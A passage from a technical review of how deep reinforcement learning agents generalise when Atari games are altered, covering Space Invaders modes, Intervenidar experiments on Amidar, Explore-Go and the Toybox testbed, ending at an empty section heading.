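The default flavour is often not the best one to start from. Rusu and colleagues ran every expert on every other flavour of its game and found that, for many flavours that combined several changes, another expert did better than the default one. Picking at random among the three best experts from other flavours gave a median of over 40% of the score of the expert trained on the target flavour in all three games, which was better than using the default agent. Choosing these experts requires test games on the new flavour, so the method doesn't help an agent cope with an unexpected change. The results do suggest that the default agents generalise poorly partly because their training was narrow.

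In *Investigating Multi-Task Pretraining and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Taiga, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) trained IMPALA agents on several flavours of one game at once, then tested and fine-tuned them on flavours they had not seen. With the total amount of training data held fixed, agents trained on more flavours did better on the new ones, even though they had spent less time on each training flavour. An advantage could remain after 200 million frames of fine-tuning, as many as researchers usually use to train an agent from scratch. Training on more flavours therefore seems to improve the features the network learns to extract from the screen, as well as giving it a head start.

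Taiga and colleagues also found that larger networks were critical as the number of training flavours grew. Small networks had remained popular for Atari because they are enough for one game in one flavour. DQN's poor transfer may therefore be partly due to its small network as well as to the single flavour it trained on, but the experiments with DQN did not vary the two together.

It is somewhat unclear how new an unseen flavour is to an agent after this kind of training. The Space Invaders modes are combinations of a few changes, so an agent that has trained with moving shields and, separately, with zigzagging bombs has already met both changes before it plays the mode that combines them. Doing well in that mode is still an achievement, because the changes interact strongly, but it is less demanding than coping with an entirely new kind of change.

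*Stop Regressing* (2024) used the same approach on a larger scale, with 63 of the 66 flavours of Asteroids and 29 of the 32 flavours of Space Invaders. For each game, it trained a single policy to play all the selected flavours, using networks of under 2 million to 44 million weights. The aim was to see how different ways of training the value estimates perform as networks grow, and the study used the flavours mainly to make the task broad enough.

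### Recent uses of the modes

Most of the recent work with the switches concerns continual learning, in which an agent trains on one task after another and should build on what it learned earlier without forgetting it. *Self-Composing Policies for Scalable Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2025), *Continual Knowledge Adaptation for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) and *Principled Fast and Meta Knowledge Learners for Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) all treat the modes of Space Invaders as a sequence of tasks. The sequence typically has ten modes, starting with the default. The other nine add moving shields, zigzagging or faster bombs, or invisible invaders. None of them makes the game easier, so the sequence is better suited to studying continual learning, where the agent practises each mode, than to diagnosing what an agent has learned from the default mode alone.

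Researchers disagree about how different the modes are. *Investigating Pre-Training Objectives for Generalization in Vision-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes them as slight changes, such as to the colour or shape of objects, and concludes that a new mode is not significantly different from the training game. *Towards Generalizable Reinforcement Learning via Causality-Guided Self-Adaptive Representations* (2024) describes them as mostly affecting how the game unfolds and rarely adding new visual elements. The second description fits the switches in Freeway and Space Invaders much better. The first paper bases its conclusion on results from agents that had trained further on the new modes, where the type of pre-training that had worked best on the original modes also worked best. These results are compatible with a large initial drop in performance, since Farebrother, Machado and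 Bowling's agents also recovered once they could practise.

The survey *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) distinguishes between holding out a map, a mode and a whole game for testing. According to the survey, a test on a new mode supports a claim about adapting to that named variant of the rules or task. In Space Invaders, an agent that copes with zigzagging bombs may still fail when the game starts with one shield or one invader missing, and none of the game's switches makes either change.

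## Amidar started from altered positions

Researchers need an editable copy of Amidar to fill in part of its grid before play begins or to remove a single enemy. *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Witty, Lee and colleagues, 2018) describes one called Intervenidar, written to test trained agents in positions that ordinary play cannot produce. In the paper's first example, an agent plays once from the normal start and once with one of the 88 line segments already filled in. The second start should be slightly easier because the player has one segment fewer to cover, but the agent collects only about a tenth of the reward.

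The work later appeared in the journal *Applied AI Letters* as *Measuring and characterizing generalization in deep reinforcement learning* (Witty, Lee and colleagues, 2021), with Kaleigh Clary as an additional author. The journal abstract contains the same conclusions and adds that the analysis focuses on deep Q-networks.

### Reachable and unreachable states

Witty and colleagues wanted a test that works even if the tester has no record of the agent's training. Without that record, good play in an unusual position is hard to interpret, because the agent may have practised that position. The tester can avoid this problem by using a position that the training game could never produce.

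They therefore sort the states of a game by how an agent could come to be in them:

- On-policy states are the ones the agent meets when it begins at the normal start and follows its own policy.
- Off-policy states are ones it does not meet in this way, although other actions from the normal start would lead there.
- Unreachable states are valid states of the game that no sequence of actions from the normal start can produce.

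A state is valid if the game's rules determine what happens next. A screen of random pixels is not a state of Amidar, so an agent's failure on it would not count against the agent. Witty and colleagues include the number of enemies and the layout of the grid in the state, but they treat a change in how the enemies move as a change of rules and test it separately.

An agent does well in a state $s$ if two conditions hold:

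$$|\hat v(s)-v_\pi(s)|<\delta \qquad\text{and}\qquad v^*(s)-v_\pi(s)<\beta$$

Here $\hat v(s)$ is the agent's estimate of its future reward from $s$, $v_\pi(s)$ is the average reward its policy $\pi$ earns from there, and $v^*(s)$ is the most any policy could earn. Because the thresholds $\delta$ and $\beta$ are small, the agent has to predict its own results accurately and play nearly as well as possible.

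Repetition means meeting both conditions in every on-policy state, interpolation means meeting them in every off-policy state, and extrapolation means meeting them in every unreachable state. For the last two, the conditions must also hold after any first action, including a bad one. An ordinary Atari score measures repetition, which Witty and colleagues consider the weakest of the three abilities.

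They illustrate the scheme with a small grid world. The agent always starts from the same square on the left and moves one column to the right at each step, either straight or diagonally. It receives a reward of 1 for reaching a goal on the other side of a wall. The squares on its usual route are on-policy, and the other squares it could reach are off-policy. The upper left corner is unreachable because the agent cannot move straight up or go back, but an agent placed there could still reach the goal.

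Suppose this agent keeps a table with a separate value for each square. If it explores enough, it will have a correct entry for every square it can reach and will pass any test of repetition or interpolation, but it will have learned nothing about the upper left corner. Most people would not say that such an agent generalises, and extrapolation is the only one of the three definitions that rules it out.

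### Value estimate error and total reward

The best possible value $v^*$ is usually unknown for a real game, so Witty and colleagues measure two other quantities. Value estimate error (VEE) is the difference between what the agent predicts and what it gets, and total accumulated reward (TAR) is the average reward it collects from the state onwards:

$$\mathrm{VEE}_\pi(s)=\hat v(s)-v_\pi(s)$$

$$\mathrm{TAR}_\pi(s)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[R_{t+1}+R_{t+2}+R_{t+3}+\cdots \,\big|\, S_t=s\big]$$

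The grid world shows why an evaluation needs both the total reward and the error in an agent's value estimate. From a square in the bottom row near the right-hand edge, it may be impossible to reach the goal, so every agent's total reward is 0. An agent that understands the grid would estimate a value near 0 there, so its error would be about 0. Another agent might estimate 0.9, and its error of 0.9 would reveal a mistake that the reward does not. In the upper left corner, a total reward of 0 is enough to show failure, because a better policy would have earned 1.

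### How the test positions were made

The agent tested was a DQN with three standard improvements: a "dueling" network that estimates the value of a state separately from the merits of each action, a double Q-loss that reduces overestimation, and prioritised replay, which repeats the most instructive experiences more often. The agent received four grey frames as input and had five movement actions. Any increase in the score counted as a reward of 1, and the episode ended when an enemy touched the player. The training reward levelled off after about 50 million actions.

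This training was very narrow. Every episode began in the same position, and the game had no randomness. Intervenidar's enemies follow a fixed timetable copied from the original game, whatever the player does. The only variety came from the agent's play, including its occasional random moves.

Witty and colleagues produced off-policy states in three ways. For human starts, four people played 30 games each, and the agent took over partway through 75 of the longer ones. For agent swaps, it took over from another trained agent. In the third method, the agent played normally for 100, 200 or up to 900 steps, made 10 or 20 random moves, and then resumed normal play.

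Off-policy states of this kind usually differ from the agent's own games in several respects at once. A position from a human's game has the player, the enemies and the filled segments in an unfamiliar combination, and a failure there does not show which of them caused the trouble. Intervenidar allows changes to one element at a time. Witty and colleagues made five, always before play began:

| Change | Details | Reward of an agent trained with the change |
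|---|---|---|
| Segment added | One new vertical segment in a random place | 94% |
| Enemy shifted | One enemy moved 1 to 20 steps along its path | 74% |
| Enemies removed | One to four of the five enemies | 14% |
| Segments filled in | One to four segments that do not touch each other | 77% |
| Random player start | Any free tile that is not right beside an enemy | 90% |

For the control in the last column, Witty and colleagues trained a separate agent on each altered game. The percentages compare that agent's reward in the altered game with the ordinary agent's reward in the ordinary game.

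### Where the reward collapsed

The ordinary agent did worst when some segments were already filled in and when the player started in a random place. In both cases it mostly stood still, and an enemy often caught it before it had covered a single segment. Witty and colleagues do not explain why it stood still. Perhaps staying put left the next screen almost unchanged, so the agent tended to make the same choice again. During training, an occasional random move would have freed it.

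Filling in segments leaves less reward to collect, but only by four of the 88 segments at most, and it doesn't change the player or the enemies. A person would presumably just start with the unfilled segments, but Witty and colleagues did not test this. The people in their study only supplied starting positions.

The agent's value estimates were too high in both off-policy and unreachable states. From the normal start, the errors were small and about equally positive and negative. Across the experiments, the error was large where the reward was low. Witty and colleagues take this as a sign that the agent's choice of actions depends on how accurately it values states.

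That correlation is weaker evidence than it looks. VEE subtracts the reward the agent earns from its estimate, so the error has to rise if the reward falls while the estimate stays roughly the same. The published comparison also divides each error by the total reward in the same condition, which strengthens the pattern further. The results still show that the agent's estimates fell much less than its rewards did, and that it predicted a good game even when it was about to earn almost nothing.

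Witty and colleagues also recorded the activations of the network's last layer, which it uses to compute action values, and measured how far those for the altered states were from those for the training data. The distances were greatest for filled segments and random player starts, the two changes that hurt the agent most. Since the activations for these states were far from any in training, the main problem does not seem to be that the network represents new states like familiar ones that call for different actions.

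### What the 14 percent means

A control agent trained with random player starts earned 90% of the ordinary reward, and one trained with filled segments earned 77%. The same kind of network can therefore play these versions of the game quite well, which is fairly convincing evidence that the ordinary agent collapsed in them, its two worst results, because of its narrow training.

The agent trained with enemies removed earned only 14% of the ordinary agent's reward. The game cannot have become that much harder, because a player could still earn about as much as the ordinary agent, or more. The enemies follow a timetable, so the player could repeat the ordinary agent's moves exactly. They would cover the same segments and survive at least as long, since removing enemies never creates a new collision. They might miss a few bonuses for catching enemies, but each of those counts as only 1 in training.

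So the 14% reflects a failure to learn. Witty and colleagues do not discuss the cause. They trained one agent for each change, and this one may have trained poorly by chance. Variety in the starting positions is a less likely explanation. Removing between one and four of five enemies can be done in only 30 ways, while shifting one enemy by up to 20 steps can be done in 100, and the agent trained with shifted enemies reached 74%.

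This control agent is not a useful baseline. If someone scored the ordinary agent as a percentage of it, the ordinary agent could lose six-sevenths of its reward and still appear to transfer perfectly. Losing reward after the removal of enemies does count against the ordinary agent, because its old moves would still have worked. But without a successful control, this test cannot separate the effect of narrow training from the algorithm's general difficulty with a changing number of enemies, so the other changes are better evidence.

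### Longer training, smaller networks and random openings

Witty and colleagues tried three remedies that resemble standard ways to reduce overfitting. They first varied the length of training, testing copies of the agent saved after 10, 20, 30 and 40 million actions. Longer training clearly raised the reward in the ordinary game, but the earlier copies did slightly better from altered positions. This small difference is only weak support for stopping early, but it suggests that more practice from the same start would not have solved the problem.

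Smaller networks helped somewhat more. Halving the size of the fully connected layers, which turn visual features into action values, gave the largest gain of the reductions tested. Removing one of the convolutional layers, which extract those features from the screen, also helped, mainly when the enemies had changed.

The most effective remedy was exploring starts, which means beginning each training episode with random moves. An agent trained with 50 random opening actions did better than the ordinary agent in every condition. It earned almost twice as much reward from human starts and in all the unreachable states, though this was still very little where the ordinary agent had earned almost nothing. With one enemy shifted, it came close to the agent trained specifically on shifted enemies, so its reward was not far below three-quarters of the ordinary reward.

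In a follow-up test, Witty and colleagues froze each agent's convolutional layers and retrained the remaining layers for 25 million steps against enemies that move by a different rule. Agents trained with random openings did not consistently adapt better than the others, as they should have if random openings had produced better visual features. In computer vision, good generalisation usually goes together with features that transfer well to new tasks. Random openings may therefore improve how the later layers use the features more than the features themselves, although with so few agents this is only a guess.

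### Failures in states the agent could have reached

In *Can Agents Run Relay Race with Strangers?*, Lan, Zhang and Hsieh (2023) in effect ran a much larger version of the agent-swap test, with 160 agents that control simulated robots. One agent started the robot moving and another took over. The second agent took over only in states from successful runs, so good performance from each state was known to be possible.

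On the hardest robot, a humanoid, PPO agents failed in 3.9% of ordinary tests but in 81.6% of takeovers from other PPO agents. The agents differed only in their random seeds, but each had learned its own way of holding the body, and their states hardly overlapped. The results varied a lot with the task. On a four-legged robot that is easy to keep upright, PPO agents failed in only 3.5% of takeovers.

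Lan and colleagues also examined the value estimates of agents trained with soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm that rewards some randomness in the agent's actions. On the humanoid, the average estimate was about 590 in an agent's own states. After a takeover from another SAC agent, it was 305 where the agent went on to succeed and 103 where it went on to fail. This is compatible with the overestimation in Amidar, because an estimate can drop and still be too high. A falling estimate can therefore serve as a warning, even if it is inaccurate. Lan and colleagues used this to improve training, restarting some episodes from the agent's own earlier states and favouring those with low estimates. The SAC agents' failure rate in takeovers from one another fell from 38.0% to 5.8%.

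In *Bad Habits*, Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023) offer what they call policy confounding as an explanation for such failures. As an agent settles into a routine, the routine creates new shortcuts. In their example, the agent sees a green or purple signal at the start of a maze and must later go to the goal of that colour. Once it always takes one path after green and another after purple, its location reveals the colour, and it no longer needs to remember the signal. When Suau and colleagues added ice that made the agent slip from one path to the other, PPO agents could no longer choose the right goal.

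Amidar offers many such shortcuts when it has a fixed start and runs on a timetable. In the agent's usual game, the enemies' positions, the player's position and the pattern of filled segments all change in step, so the agent can choose its next move from any one of them. A network that relied on the pattern of filled segments would no longer have a reliable cue if an experimenter filled in another segment. Nobody has shown that this happened in Intervenidar, but it would fit the results.

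The choice of algorithm may affect how easily these habits form. Suau (2025), in *Breaking Habits*, compares two ways of updating a policy in three simple environments. One uses the estimated value $Q(s,a)$ of an action, and the other uses its advantage, which is how much better the action is than the policy's average in that state. For an agent that represents the state properly, the advantage can be written as

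$$A(s,a)=\big(1-\pi(a\mid s)\big)\big(Q(s,a)-\tilde Q(s,\neg a)\big)$$

where $\tilde Q(s,\neg a)$ is the average value of the other actions. The first factor shrinks towards zero as an action becomes routine, so the agent stops reinforcing what it already does nearly every time. In Suau's experiments, agents trained with advantages coped with unfamiliar routes, while those trained with raw values did not.

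A2C and PPO both use advantages, but these give limited protection, since PPO still failed in the icy maze and on the humanoid. DQN is protected differently, because it also learns from stored experience of its earlier, less settled policies. The Amidar results suggest that this protection is limited too.

### Why practice in reachable states can help in unreachable ones

Random opening moves lead only to reachable states, yet they improved the agent's play in unreachable ones. Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer, at Delft University of Technology, later studied this effect more systematically in *The Role of Diverse Replay for Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning* (2023). They define a state as reachable if some sequence of actions can lead to it in training with nonzero probability, much as in the Amidar study. They trained DQN agents on 40 starting positions in a grid of four rooms, where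 the agent must find its way through doorways to a goal.

The reachable test changed only where the agent stood and which way it faced, and the unreachable test also moved the doorways. Agents that explored for longer during training did better on both tests, although their training scores were about the same. The averages come from 100 seeds, so the finding is much firmer than those of the Amidar study, which relied on single agents.

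The Delft agents had an easier task in one respect. They trained on many layouts drawn from the same distribution as the test layouts, so they had a chance to learn that doorways can move. The Amidar agent had only played one board, with five enemies that always followed the same schedule, and nothing in its training indicated that any of this could change.

*Explore-Go* (Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues, 2024) explains the benefit with a cross-shaped grid in which the agent has to walk to the centre. Each of the four training tasks has its own background colour and starting arm. An agent that always takes the shortest route sees each colour with only one correct action, so it can learn to choose by colour. If it also practises from the other arms, it sees every colour with every action, and colour no longer indicates which action is correct. The agent is then more likely to cope with a colour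 it has never seen. The same reasoning could explain the effect of random openings in Amidar, which would have paired each arrangement of the enemies with a wider range of player positions and filled segments.

The Explore-Go method puts this into practice by having the agent explore for a random number of steps, without regard to reward, at the start of each training episode. The position it reaches becomes its starting position. In the cross-shaped grid, the agent explores by making up to eight random moves, much like the random openings in Intervenidar. Unlike Intervenidar, Explore-Go leaves these steps out of the main agent's training data. Neither this paper nor its successor cites Witty and colleagues, and the two groups seem to have arrived at the distinction independently.

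In the first results on Procgen, a set of 16 games that generate a new level for each episode, Explore-Go seemed to help in three games and do slight harm in two, with no clear difference in the other 11. Weltevrede and colleagues suspected that their exploring agent had not travelled far enough to find interesting new starts.

*Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation* (Weltevrede, Horsch and colleagues, 2024) reports that adding random moves to a DQN agent's stored experience in the four-room grid slightly improved its results on unreachable layouts but made its value estimates less accurate. An agent often does not follow up on a random move, so it never learns what good play from the resulting state would have earned. Explore-Go avoids this by letting the agent play on normally from each new start. It produced more accurate estimates and better results on new layouts than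 a rival method that explored more of the grid. Most of the tasks tested involve reaching a particular place, so it is uncertain how much Explore-Go would help in Amidar, where the player must cover the whole board and avoid moving enemies.

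## How Toybox rebuilds three Atari games

Toybox makes Breakout, Amidar and Space Invaders editable, whereas Intervenidar covers only one game. Researchers can use Toybox in place of the ALE without changing their training programs. John Foley of Smith College and Emma Tosch, Kaleigh Clary and David Jensen of the University of Massachusetts Amherst presented it at a workshop of the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2018, and a longer paper followed in 2019. According to *The Reinforcement Learning Toybox*, the notes to an early release, the first public version contained only Breakout, and the team held back the other games and the tests until a peer-reviewed venue accepted the work.

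### Two gaps in the ALE

In the 2019 paper, Tosch and colleagues give two reasons for rebuilding games that already run well in an emulator. One is that researchers can change very little within an ALE game.

Researchers also cannot use the ALE to answer counterfactual questions about what the agent would have done if one thing had been different. Suppose an agent sends the ball through a gap in the Breakout wall. It may have aimed at the gap, or it may always send the ball there. Watching more ordinary games may not show which explanation is right, because both can predict the same play. It would help to return to the same moment, move the gap, and see where the ball goes.

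For an edit $e$ to a state $s$, the researcher wants to know

$$\Delta_e(s)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[G \mid S_t=e(s)\big]-\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[G \mid S_t=s\big]$$

where $\pi$ is the agent's policy and $G$ is whatever the researcher measures from that moment on, such as the score or the time until a certain brick disappears. Ordinary play in the ALE gives an estimate of the second term. The first requires the edited state $e(s)$, and the ALE has no direct way to build one. It exports the screen image or the console's memory, with no labels to show which part holds the position of the ball.

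The 2019 paper overstates the difficulty when it calls its experiments impossible in the ALE. In the 2018 paper, Tosch and colleagues say only that such tests would require a lot of time working out what each part of the memory does. Delfosse and colleagues later did this work for HackAtari, so some edits of this kind are now possible in the original games.

Researchers could already alter the picture an agent receives, its actions or its reward. Toybox also lets them alter the game's state and rules.

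### Config and State

The game logic is in Rust, a compiled language suited to fast programs, with a layer of Python on top for researchers to use. Tosch and colleagues set themselves four requirements:

- Toybox should draw its images on the computer's main processor, since the neural network will probably be using the graphics processor.
- It should run at least as fast as the emulated games.
- Researchers should be able to change the bricks, the board or the invaders by supplying new data, without writing Rust or recompiling anything.
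- It should work through OpenAI Gym, a standard Python interface between training programs and environments, as a drop-in replacement for the ALE.

To meet the last requirement, the Python code in the Toybox repository imitates the ALE and builds on the class that Gym uses for Atari games, so a training program only has to load Toybox's Breakout instead of the ALE's. The researcher still has to make sure both versions go through the same preprocessing.

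Each game keeps its data in two structures. Config holds what the game normally sets only at the start of an episode, and State holds what may change from one frame to the next. Toybox's *Developing New Games*, a guide for programmers, explains that some facts appear in both. Config has the starting value, State has the current one, and the game needs Config to restart.

A change to State affects the game in progress and disappears at the next restart, while a change to Config applies to every game from then on. Editing State is therefore suited to testing how an agent reacts to a missing brick at one moment, and editing Config to training an agent on an altered game or testing it on many.

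Toybox can export both structures as JSON, a plain-text format that lists each field by name, and can read them back. A variation is therefore a short text file, which another team can load to test its agents on the same altered game.

### Replacing the enemies in Amidar

The 2019 paper includes code for an edit that gives Amidar five enemies that chase the player, to test whether an agent has learned to avoid enemies. The test requires replacing the standard enemies with a type that moves by a different rule, because the standard ones move in fixed loops, which Toybox stores as a table of positions. If a researcher moves one into the player's path, it jumps to the next position in its table. Witty and colleagues avoided this problem in Intervenidar by shifting an enemy along its own path.

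The program goes through these steps:

1. It asks Toybox for the current Config, which arrives as JSON and becomes an ordinary Python dictionary.
2. It replaces the list called `enemies` with an empty one. If it stopped here, the game would have no enemies at all.
3. It adds five entries of the type `EnemyTargetPlayer`. Each has its own starting position, faces right, and has a field called `player_seen` that is empty to begin with.
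4. It sends the dictionary back as JSON, and Toybox rebuilds its own Config from the text.
5. It resets the game through Gym and runs 30 trials. In each one the agent plays until the player dies or a step limit runs out, while the program logs what happens.

The new enemies wander, turning at random, until the player is in their line of sight, then head for the player's location. The agent is not told about the change and still has to work from the screen image.

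Editing the list this way changes the rules of the game and makes it harder for anyone, so a lower score would not by itself show that the agent had failed to learn about enemies. Toybox includes two milder alternatives, enemies that choose a random direction at every junction and enemies that sweep back and forth across the board, so a researcher can compare several kinds of movement.

A researcher can mix the existing types of enemy freely by editing data, but an enemy that moves in a new way needs new Rust code. *Developing New Games* describes what a programmer has to supply for a new game, including the structures that users can intervene on and the functions that convert them to and from JSON.

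Fetching and rewriting JSON by hand is somewhat laborious, and the repository now also contains an intervention API, a programming interface for changing the three games. The early release had no testing framework.

### Editing a game in progress

The same approach works in the middle of a game. The researcher pauses the game, exports State, changes it, loads the changed version and resumes play. If they keep a copy of the original State, they can run the agent from both versions and compare the results to estimate each term in the formula above.

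Comparing two conditions usually takes more than one pair of runs, because Toybox's Breakout and Space Invaders both have random elements and many trained agents choose their actions partly at random. In the 2018 experiments, Tosch and colleagues ran 30 trials for each condition.

Frame stacking is another complication, because just after an edit the agent's stack contains frames from both before and after the change. If the edit moved a ball across the screen, the ball looks as if it is moving very fast. This could distort a test of the agent's next action, but the effect ends after a few steps, and the researcher can avoid it by refilling the stack with frames of the edited state.

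When researchers edit the state in Toybox rather than the pixels on the screen, the game draws the result in its usual way. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) point out in *Exploratory Not Explanatory* that changing the pixels can produce an image the game would never draw, and an agent's response to such an image may mean little. They also used the object positions that Toybox reports, so they did not have to find the objects in the image.

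When Toybox converts the JSON back, it reports an error if the text does not fit the structure, for example because a field has the wrong type. But the researcher has to judge whether the position makes sense in Breakout and whether ordinary play could ever lead to it.

### Speed with and without Gym

Training takes tens of millions of frames, so a slow rebuilt game would be of little use. Tosch and colleagues timed both systems on a MacBook Air and averaged the results of 30 trials of 10,000 steps each. The figures are in thousands of frames per second.

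| Game | ALE, raw | Toybox, raw | ALE through Gym | Toybox through Gym |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 52 | 230 | 3.4 | 7.2 |
| Amidar | 61 | 250 | 3.0 | 6.0 |
| Space Invaders | 55 | 120 | 3.9 | 5.2 |

Without Gym, Toybox runs more than four times as fast as the ALE in Breakout and Amidar and about twice as fast in Space Invaders. Most researchers would use it through Gym, where it is about twice as fast in Breakout and Amidar and a third faster in Space Invaders.

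The reason is that Gym slows both systems down by about 95%. It is easier to see what happens by converting the rates into time per frame:

$$t_{\text{total}} = t_{\text{game}} + t_{\text{Gym}}$$

For Breakout in the ALE, the total is roughly 294 microseconds, with 19 for the game itself and 275 for everything else. In Toybox, the total is 139 microseconds, with 4 for the game and 135 for the rest. Even an infinitely fast version of Breakout would therefore have reduced the ALE's total only to 275 microseconds.

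By the same arithmetic, the remaining gain comes mostly from the Gym layer, where Toybox spends about half as long as the ALE does. This saves far more time than the 15 microseconds Toybox saves on the game. Tosch and colleagues don't break down the Gym overhead, but it can't just be the time spent calling Rust or C++ from Python, because the raw figures already include that.

At these rates, the laptop would need about four hours to produce 50 million frames of Breakout through Gym with the ALE and about two with Toybox. Updating the neural network takes additional time, which Toybox does not reduce. Toybox can run even faster if it draws in grey from the start, but Tosch and colleagues left this option out of the comparison because the ALE had no equivalent. JAXtari later reversed Toybox's first requirement by running the games on the graphics processor.

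### Why an exact copy is out of reach

Tosch and colleagues checked the rebuilt games by sending each one and its original the same sequence of actions and comparing the screens. The screens look very similar, but the researchers did not expect an exact match. They had no source code or formal specification, so they had to infer the rules from play, and inferring a program's rules from its output is extremely hard in general. Much of an Atari game's behaviour also depends on the console's hardware and on tables of stored values. The 2018 paper concludes that copying the physics "bug-for-bug" is nearly impossible.

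Some differences between Toybox's games and the originals are visible. The console could not draw every moving object in every frame, so an enemy can seem to be missing from a single frame of the original Amidar. The original also starts unusually, so the team could not line up the two versions of Amidar at exactly the same point in the sequence. Toybox's versions of Breakout and Space Invaders have random elements, so they cannot match the originals exactly.

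JAXtari's makers accept the same limitation. Delfosse and colleagues advise against using it as a substitute where exact emulation matters.

The team's standard for a good copy changed between the two papers. In 2018 it aimed for a game that people could not tell apart from the original. By 2019 it had collected feedback from Atari enthusiasts but no longer considered human judgement sufficient, because people and neural networks are sensitive to different things. A person might miss a slight change that ruins an agent's play, or be distracted by noise that doesn't affect the agent. The new standard was that agents should end up performing about equally well in both versions.

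### The fidelity check

To test this, Tosch and colleagues used three training algorithms, A2C, ACKTR and PPO, with the default settings in OpenAI Baselines, a public collection of reinforcement-learning algorithms. For each game, they trained ten agents with each algorithm for 50 million steps, varying only the random seed, and averaged each agent's score over 30 plays. They ranked the agents by score in the ALE and in Toybox to see whether the algorithms came in a similar order in both.

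The ten seeds were a response to a problem the same four researchers had studied separately. *Let's Play Again* (Clary, Foley and colleagues, 2019) showed that Baselines agents vary so much that the usual summary statistics are unreliable, and recommended reporting the whole distribution of scores. In the fidelity check, for example, one ACKTR agent hardly learned Breakout, with average scores below 2. A comparison based on that agent alone would have suggested a serious fault in the game or the algorithm.

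The results differ by game:

- In Breakout, the scores and rankings were similar apart from the failed agent. Toybox also keeps the original's scoring.
- In Amidar, the rankings were similar too, and each agent's score varied little from game to game, since the game has no randomness in either version.
- In Space Invaders, the scores are not comparable. Toybox has only the first level, while agents in the ALE can go on to later levels that differ considerably from it. The team had no way to detect a change of level in the ALE, so it could not stop the agents there, and let them play on in both versions.

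Tosch and colleagues conclude that the performance is sufficiently similar. This seems fair for Breakout and Amidar, at least for studying how these algorithms learn games of this kind. But the check is weaker than it may appear, because they did not set a numerical threshold for "sufficiently similar" or report a statistic of how well the rankings agree. They had also adjusted the games to bring the agents' scores closer together, so the match is partly a result of that tuning and not an independent test of it.

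A more basic problem is that the check covers only the unaltered games, while Toybox is designed for altering them. Agents with equal scores may have learned quite different policies and could react differently to the same edit. *Measuring Interventional Robustness in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proposes a measure of a related kind of variation. It defines a training procedure as robust if the agents it produces take very similar actions under intervention, despite incidental differences in training such as the order of the data. Comparing ALE agents with Toybox agents in this way would give better evidence that findings carry over between ALE and Toybox, but it would require making the same edits in both.

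### Limits of the three games

Toybox has only three games, so it cannot show whether a weakness is common across Atari. The team chose these games because they differ in type (a paddle game, a maze and a shooter) and because readers were likely to know them. None is known for requiring long-range planning, unlike Montezuma's Revenge.

Space Invaders is the least useful of the three games, partly because it has only one level. Tosch and colleagues call their version "fairly uninteresting", since an agent that picks moves at random can do fairly well in it. If random play earns a good score, the effect of an edit on the score is hard to see, and a researcher has to look at something else, such as where the agent spends its time.

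Some of the rules in the rebuilt games are also guesses. After watching Amidar's enemies, the team decided that they follow fixed loops, although published descriptions of the game give a different rule. The team's conclusion seems reasonable, and the similar scores support it, but they could easily have missed a pattern that appears only in rare situations. This matters more for altered games, because edits often create rare situations. For example, nobody can check what the original Breakout would do with a ball launched at an angle that its program never uses.

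### State of the project

Toybox is still available, but development seems to have stopped. According to Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, the main repository was created in August 2018 and last changed on 1 April 2022. As of the index's last check, in August 2025, the repository had 35 open issues. Its owners had not archived it, so they could still resume work or accept improvements from others, which the project's notes invite.

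Anyone who wants to use Toybox now will probably run into outdated software. According to its notes, the code works with Python 3.6 and 3.7, which Python's developers no longer support, and may not work with other versions. The sample behavioural tests are in a separate repository, which Toybox's owners froze in March 2021. That repository depends on Python 3.5 and the first generation of TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library. The games themselves are separate Rust programs with their own repository, so most of the difficulty will probably come from the surrounding tools.

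## What Toybox tests showed about trained agents

Tosch and colleagues used Toybox to check specific claims about how trained agents play, including the well-known claim that agents learn to dig tunnels through the wall in Breakout. Their agents could return a ball launched at almost any angle, but they aimed it poorly. They kept sending it to the same part of the wall even when the researchers had nearly finished a tunnel elsewhere.

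### Acceptance tests

Tosch and colleagues call their method acceptance testing, a software engineering term for checking that a program does what its users need before they accept it. In machine learning, testing usually means measuring average performance on data held back from training. An acceptance test checks a claim about behaviour, such as that the agent can quickly remove the last brick, by putting the agent in a situation where it either passes or fails.

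The Toybox researchers do not object to an agent that fits one game very closely, as long as it will only play that game and nobody makes wider claims about its reasoning.

The Breakout tests in the 2018 paper used two agents trained on Toybox's version of the game, using PPO with the default settings in OpenAI Baselines. The first trained for 10 million steps and averaged 407 points, with a standard deviation of 86. The second trained for 50 million steps and averaged 777, with a standard deviation of 154. The game has two walls, each worth 432 points, so the first agent typically got through most of one wall and the second through most of both.

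In every test the agent had one life, one wall and the equivalent of four minutes of human play. It failed if it lost the ball or ran out of time. The researchers ran 30 trials for each condition.

### The last brick

A player has to remove every brick to win Breakout, and may well lose a ball when only one brick is left. Tosch and colleagues expected an agent that understands how the ball moves to clear that last brick quickly. They started each agent with a single brick standing and counted the steps until it was gone. They ran 30 trials for each of the 108 bricks in the wall, or 3,240 trials per agent.

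They present the results as a coloured map of the wall. The colour of brick $i$ depends on

$$c_i=\frac{1}{\mathrm{median}(n_{i,1},\dots,n_{i,30})}$$

where $n_{i,j}$ is the number of steps the agent needed in trial $j$. Bright yellow stands for a median of about 20 steps and dark red for about 400. The median keeps a few very long trials from dominating, but the reciprocal makes slow bricks look more alike than they are. Going from 20 steps to 40 lowers $c_i$ by 0.025, while going from 200 to 400 lowers it by only 0.0025.

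The shortest and longest times to remove a brick were about the same for both agents, but the agent with more training removed many more bricks quickly. The researchers had expected the maps to be symmetrical but found no obvious pattern in either. They concluded that the agents are not particularly good at aiming at the last brick.

This is probably right, but the test has no baseline. A player who returns every ball without aiming would also hit some bricks sooner than others, depending on how the ball is launched and where it bounces. Tosch and colleagues did not test such a player, or a human, so it is hard to say whether the agents aimed badly or not at all. Even 400 steps (about 27 seconds, if each step lasts four frames) is well within the time limit, so the agents seem to have eventually removed the slow bricks in most trials, although the researchers do not say how they counted failed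 trials in the medians.

Training also gives an agent little reason to improve at this. With a discount of 0.99, a common setting, a brick hit 400 steps from now adds less than 0.02 to the value the agent tries to maximise. The agent may also rarely get to the last brick in training, especially if it clears less than one full wall on average.

### Unusual launch angles

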